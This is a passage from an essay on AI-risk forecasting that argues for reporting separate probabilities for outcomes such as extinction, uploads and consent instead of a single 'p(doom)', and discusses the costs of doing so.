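| Only uploads or altered humans, by consent and in control | 4% |
| Only uploads or altered humans, without consent or control | 4% |
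| Nobody left, by informed choice | 1% |
| Nobody left, and not by choice | 11% |

Readers can add up whichever outcomes they care about. Biological extinction (counting fewer than 5,000 surviving humans as extinction) comes to 20%, extinction without consent to 15%, and lineage extinction to 12%. Answers to the summit's original question could range from 29%, which leaves out every outcome people chose, to 38%, which includes every future except the first. Two people who disagree about uploads can both use the table and argue only about the rows that mention uploads.

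### The costs

Four questions take more work than one, and people give each of them less attention. Participants in the institute's study had about an hour for each of four main questions but only about ten minutes for each of 33 others. The poll on AGI doom got 21 answers to its first question but only five to seven to each of its last few. One commenter counted 25 question marks in the poll and said a proper response would take many hours.

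Separate questions also make the judgement calls visible, but someone must still decide whether the advice was independent, whether the alternative was decent and how altered a person has to be. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked whether AI models would display certain worrying goals by 2030, one participant complained that the answer depended so heavily on who was judging that the forecast was "essentially meaningless".

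An expert panel could judge consent. The institute took this approach to "powerful AI", which would count as having arrived once more than 60% of a panel of US economists agreed that it had. For consent, both sides would have to trust the panel, and in the institute's study they mostly didn't trust each other's experts. The median sceptic would not have changed their forecast if three of five well-known alignment researchers had halved theirs.

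The results are also harder to summarise, because a group's medians for separate outcomes need not add up to its median for the whole. The sceptics' medians for a bad outcome before 2100, in the following century and from then until 3023 add up to 39.6%, but their median for no bad outcome in the whole period was 70%, which leaves only 30% for a bad one.

The largest drawback of reporting several probabilities is that there is no single headline figure. People use p(doom) because it fits in a sentence, and a journalist given seven probabilities will probably print one of them or add up the wrong ones. A forecaster can make this less likely by choosing the headline figure herself and naming the outcome in the same sentence, such as "an 11% chance that by 2100 nobody is left, and not by choice". This is longer than "my p(doom) is 11%", but readers don't have to guess whether uploads count as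 survivors.
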